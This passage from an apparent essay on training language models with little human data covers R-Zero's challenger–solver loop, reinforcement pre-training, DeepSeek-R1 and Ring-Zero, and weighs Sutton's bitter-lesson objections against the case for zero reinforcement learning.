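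Other self-derived rewards have the same limit. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared methods that reward agreement among answers with methods that reward the model's confidence. All of them strengthened the model's initial preferences. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended more on the base model than on the researchers' settings. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong, so the researchers still see a use for these methods on a particular small set of problems.

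### Questions and answers from the same source

*Absolute Zero* removes human questions but keeps a reliable checker, while *TTRL* keeps human questions but removes the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes both the human questions and the answers. It trains two copies of a base model in turn, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them.

The Solver attempts each new problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, the Challenger earns

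$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest, at 1, when five of the ten attempts agree. It falls to 0.4 when eight agree and to 0 when all ten do. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the researchers keep those on which three to seven attempts agree. The Solver trains on these with GRPO, using its own majority answer as the correct one.

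People have less influence here than in ordinary zero RL, but they still wrote the Challenger's prompt. In it, they request a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and they list suitable fields such as algebra and geometry. The model learned what such problems look like from the competition problems in its pretraining data.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests after three rounds. The third column shows what happened when the Challenger had no training and simply wrote problems from the prompt:

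| Base model | Before | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, more than two-thirds of the gain came without training the Challenger. The OctoThinker models, based on Llama, had gone through extra mid-training, so for them, too, "zero data" describes only the last stage of training.

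Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on human-labelled mathematics problems. It averaged about 50.5 over the same seven tests, hardly better than R-Zero's 49.9. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone.

But the loop did not keep going. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, from a separate set of measurements. Two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini, judged how many of the Solver's majority answers were actually right:

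| Round | Mathematics average | Right according to GPT-4o | Right according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

The Challenger learned to write harder problems. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly and 47% of the third round's. But as the problems became harder, the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often. This conflict is built into the method, because the Challenger's reward is highest for problems that divide the Solver's answers, and the majority vote is least reliable on those problems. An ambiguous problem can also divide the vote and receive a high reward.

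Wrong answers are probably not the only cause of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its majority answers were right, while Qwen3-4B kept improving until fewer than half of its majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output. They found that it helps to use a separate copy of the model for each role. When one model played both roles, its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its majority answers were right.

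Later systems bring in information from outside the model. *Agent0* adds tools to the contest between two copies of a model, because earlier training loops were limited to what the model already knew. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver on questions that require a search engine. Nobody writes its training questions or answers, but the facts come from the documents it searches, and people wrote most documents of this kind.

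### Subjects without a reliable check

DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. Checking only the last line would not work, because a proof ends with the statement given in the question.

Formal proof checking solves part of this problem. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a programming language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The reward is as clear as it is when checking a numerical answer, and a wrong argument cannot earn it by luck. But somebody first has to translate the question into the formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. People also have to write the language and its libraries of definitions, although they can reuse them for any number of proofs.

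There are no such rules for grading an essay, so DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples. A model can replace some of the human judgement. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, judging each pair four times with the responses in random order. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses. This saves human labour, but DeepSeek-V3 had learned from human examples what a good response looks like, and people wrote the criteria in its instructions.

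Self-training work is also moving in this direction. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. If the judge comes from the same model as the solver, it may share the solver's blind spots, as the answers in a majority vote do.

A more promising possibility is to use tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In the Countdown game, for example, finding a solution takes some searching, but checking one takes a moment. He and colleagues found that rewards based on this difference kept improving a model without the collapse they had seen with rewards based on votes and confidence. They call the evidence preliminary. It is also unclear what to do about essays, where recognising a good one can be nearly as hard as writing it.

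### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Pretraining text is the largest human input, and some researchers now apply reinforcement learning to it directly. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) rewards the model for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text. Every position in a web page becomes a question whose answer is the token that follows. This provides trillions of questions that nobody has to write or label.

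RLP, a related method, has the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward is the amount by which the reasoning improves the prediction, which can be written as

$$r = \log_2 p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far, reasoning}) - \log_2 p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose the text so far is "96 cookies among 16 people makes" and the next token is "6". If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.2 without reasoning and 0.8 after writing that 96 ÷ 16 = 6, the reward is 2. Reasoning that makes "6" less likely gets a negative reward. This reward gives the model some credit for reasoning that helps only a little, which a right-or-wrong check does not.

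Both methods still need human text, but they use it differently. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to copy the text. These methods also use the text as the reference for scoring the model's output, so the model depends on it for rewards as well as knowledge. The methods could remove the need for separate collections of questions and answers, and could extend training to subjects without short, checkable results. They cannot replace ordinary pretraining from the start, because a model with random weights could not write reasoning that helps it predict anything.

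Zhang, Neubig and Yue came closer to training without human text, since their small models learned only from computer-generated word problems. But people wrote the program that generated the problems, and they chose its arithmetic operations and story settings. The models also learned only one kind of problem. Training a general reasoning model this way would require a generator that covers far more of what people write about, and it is unclear how anyone would build one without drawing on human text.

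## What do the two sides of the bitter-lesson dispute make of it?

Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers at DeepSeek and Ant Group present zero RL as a case of computation replacing human guidance. Sutton himself thinks a language model, which learns from what people have written, is the wrong place to start.

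### DeepSeek's recipe of questions, checks and computation

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation rather than large-scale human annotation. It predicts that machines trained this way will surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate well, however difficult people find it.

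R1-Zero is good evidence for the point about annotation. For the problem about Beth's cookies, a person has to supply only the question and the answer, 6, and the model can practise the steps as often as computation allows. But the point about annotation is narrower than the bitter lesson. If reinforcement learning unlocks potential that pretraining created, the human text used in pretraining is partly responsible for the result.

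The recipe also requires a verifier that is fast as well as reliable. Software tests can show whether a repair to a program works, yet R1 scored only 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's researchers explain that the tests were too slow for them to use reinforcement learning on software engineering at scale. They say pure reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks without a reliable verifier, such as writing.

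One claim by DeepSeek's researchers goes further than their evidence. They first hypothesize that human reasoning patterns may limit exploration, but in the supplement they write that the study demonstrates that supervised fine-tuning may hold a model back. Their comparison of R1-Zero with R1 cannot show this, because R1 first learned from edited versions of R1-Zero's solutions.

### Did scale replace human design in Ring-Zero?

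Tang and colleagues invoke the bitter lesson by name. They write that scale made "hand-crafted heuristics redundant", because their trillion-parameter model organised and checked its reasoning without the special reward their smaller model had needed.

Their own training process only partly supports this. They report that scaling up zero RL alone tends to produce unreadable, repetitive reasoning, and they developed a four-stage process to fix that. Some of their fixes are consistent with the bitter lesson. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says the lesson allows "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. Correcting a rounding mismatch between two programs fits that description because it requires no knowledge of how to solve a mathematics problem.

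Other decisions, such as preferring short traces, built a human view of good reasoning into the training. Tang and colleagues call their method of controlling length a "heuristic workaround" and would prefer a single training objective that covers both quality and length. They also found that too many easy problems slowed learning, and concluded that problems should get harder as the model improves.

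The last stage, which taught the model to work within three length budgets, even seems to have lowered its best scores. The comparison below uses the same technique for handling longer text before and after that stage:

| Test | Before length budgets | After, with the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 75.5% | 72.7% |

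The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of good, very long training examples and interference from the two shorter budgets. The loss may be acceptable because users gained control over how long the model reasons. Human design was still relevant in a model with a trillion weights, but here it came with lower accuracy.

The two model sizes are also hard to compare directly. The larger model did better on AIME 2024 after fewer steps (3,600 against 5,200), which Tang and colleagues describe as better sample efficiency. But it uses 63 billion weights for each token, while the smaller one uses only 7.4 billion. If their answers were about equally long, the larger model's run took roughly six times as much computation.

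That result fits the lesson's claim that more computation helps, but it does not compare computation with human design. To make that comparison, the researchers would have had to train the trillion-weight model both with and without the special reward, because the reward might still have improved the model's accuracy.

### Sutton's objection to starting from a language model

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave his reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that large language models mimic people and are "not about figuring out what to do". He distinguishes predicting what a person would say, which they can do, from predicting what will happen in the world.

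Patel replied that imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. This closely matches the case for zero RL. Sutton disagreed. He said that something counts as prior knowledge only if there is a truth to check it against, and that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say.

This objection fits pretraining much better than it fits zero RL. If a base model responds to Beth's problem with another question about cookies, that is a plausible continuation, and pretraining gives no reason to call it wrong. Once reinforcement learning starts, an answer of 6 earns a reward and 96 does not, so training can test the habits the model inherited from pretraining. For example, Kou and colleagues deliberately planted a habit of writing "Wait", and reinforcement learning removed it.

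Patel made a similar point by mentioning that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different from the physical world, where the consequences of actions have to be learned. In mathematics, he said, working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection about goals therefore has little force for the mathematics on which researchers have mostly tested zero RL.

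Sutton also makes a historical argument that does not depend on goals. He accepts that researchers could start with human knowledge and then add a scalable method, and that this need not be bad. But in practice, he said, it "has always turned out to be bad". He tentatively suggests that researchers become psychologically attached to the human-knowledge approach, and others with more scalable methods overtake them.

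Some evidence suggests that models can get locked in as well. Fine-tuning on short solutions lowered the accuracy that Mistral-Small-24B later reached, and Yue and colleagues think that pretraining keeps a model's attempts close to familiar text. But neither shows that a language model without pretraining would eventually do better, as AlphaGo Zero did without human games.

### Generalisation and credit for individual steps

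Sutton's third objection is about generalisation, or how training on some problems affects performance on others. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, finds a solution to the training problems, but that nothing in the method makes this solution work well on new ones. When models do generalise, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting them until they did.

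Patel pointed out that language models had progressed from simple addition to olympiad problems that require many different techniques. Sutton was not persuaded, because nobody knows exactly what these models were trained on. The concern is justified for Qwen2.5, which had memorised some test problems, but less so for the small models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on data they controlled. Those models generalised to longer problems, but not to a setting that barely appeared in that data.

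Zero RL also omits a part of reinforcement learning that Sutton considers basic, the value function, which predicts the final outcome. He described how a chess program can use one to learn before a game ends. Capturing a piece raises the prediction, and that increase immediately reinforces the move. GRPO has no value function and gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a model reaches the correct answer after a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the useful steps.

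In principle, a value function could separate the two, but so far it has not clearly helped in zero RL. Hu and colleagues used one and did about as well as DeepSeek had with GRPO on the same base model. When they relied more on the value function's later predictions, as in Sutton's chess example, their training became less stable.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton had taken a more favourable view of DeepSeek's work earlier in 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay he wrote with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero research. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that high-quality human data is running out and that AI systems will come to learn mostly from their own interactions. They count DeepSeek's results as a success in replacing expert-generated data with self-generated data, and they quote its researchers on giving a model incentives instead of teaching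 it how to solve a problem.

Their main mathematical example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Its use of human proofs is hard to reconcile with Sutton's later statement that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. The essay's claim that human examples can get a system started, provided it then learns mainly from experience, is easier to defend.

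By that standard, R1-Zero had only begun to learn from experience. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Even at an average of 10,000 tokens each, they would total 53 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion in its pretraining data. The answers were much more relevant to mathematics than most web pages, so their share of the tokens understates their effect. Even so, R1-Zero was far from the future Silver and Sutton describe, in which experience will "dwarf the scale of human data".

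R1-Zero also lacks most of the features that they expect of such systems:

| Silver and Sutton's expectation | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Learning continues over a long lifetime | It practises separate questions, and its weights stay fixed after training |
| The system acts on its environment and observes the results | It writes text and receives a score |
| Rewards come from the environment | Rewards come from reference answers, code tests and a format rule |
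| Reasoning is not limited to human terms | It reasons mainly in English and Chinese |

The rewards are a borderline case. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action rather than its consequences, because a system trained on such rewards cannot discover a strategy that the expert does not appreciate. Running a program against tests measures consequences. In mathematics, people settle the reference answer in advance, but the model can still earn the reward with a method that no expert would have chosen.

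Science questions are more of a problem. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. A system trained this way 300 years ago, they write, might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms. R1-Zero's training included multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers. If an answer reflects a mistaken theory, GRPO rewards the model for reproducing the mistake, and training with more computation reinforces it further.

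They also consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. Zero RL has produced little evidence for this idea so far. R1-Zero sometimes switched between two human languages, and the much larger Ring-Zero picked up internet forum slang. Developers may not want a model to move much further from ordinary human language because, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, less human ways of thinking could make AI systems harder to interpret.

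DeepSeek's researchers also want models to learn from the world. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they suggest using search engines, compilers and even chemical or biological reagents to check results. This would make the answer key less important but slow verification a bigger problem. Even a drug designed with the help of AI needs real-world trials, which Silver and Sutton note cannot be finished overnight.

### Whether the head start has to come from people

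Sutton accepts that a system can start with prior knowledge. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice they have been enemies. He expects people to copy a robot that has already learned a great deal and let the copy keep learning. He objects to systems that get their knowledge from people and then stop learning, a description that fits R1-Zero.

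His Oak Lab co-founder, Khurram Javed, offers a useful test in the same Sequoia Capital interview, asking who would produce synthetic training data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. R1-Zero's training would have continued only until the supply of questions ran out. Zhao and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* comes closer to passing because the model writes its own problems, though people still chose what kinds it would write. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest in this argument, since Oak Lab is trying to build agents that learn continually from experience.

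The two sides disagree partly about how people learn. Sutton told Patel that infants try things and see what happens, and that imitation is a small addition to this. Physics World reported that Silver made a similar comparison, showing an audience a video of a baby playing with toys. Patel argued that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. R1-Zero learned in the opposite order from Sutton's infant, through a vast amount of imitation and then a little trial and error. Animals don't learn in that order, but this does not show that the order is wrong for a machine.

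### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the dispute is about what to call pretraining. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They improved enormously by using computation to absorb the internet, but he expects their reliance on it to hold them back eventually, because it is finite. Tang and colleagues emphasise the computation and describe their training as free of human-annotated data. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, and another experiment would not settle whether web text, or an answer key, should count as built-in human knowledge.

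Even researchers who favour zero RL disagree on the factual question of whether human text limits what a model can eventually learn. Tang and colleagues call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. DeepSeek's researchers expect machines to surpass people wherever a good verifier exists. Both could be right if new results need only new combinations of known techniques. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with nested functions offers some support for this.

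Whether success on checkable problems carries over to other tasks is also a factual question. Patel asked why the approach that worked for mathematics could not extend to other domains. R1-Zero's results suggest that success does not carry over automatically, since training made the model worse at following format instructions. R1 did much better after further training with other examples and rewards, so the weakness comes at least partly from what R1-Zero practised rather than from starting with a language model.

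Sutton predicts that systems that learn from experience will overtake those that depend on human text, which would make language models another instance of the bitter lesson. But he told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of AI research and need not hold for the next 70. The most direct test would be to give two systems the same computation and problems, with one starting from human text and the other learning from experience alone, and compare how well they perform in the end. For reasoning in ordinary language, researchers would first have to find a way for the system without human text to earn its first rewards.
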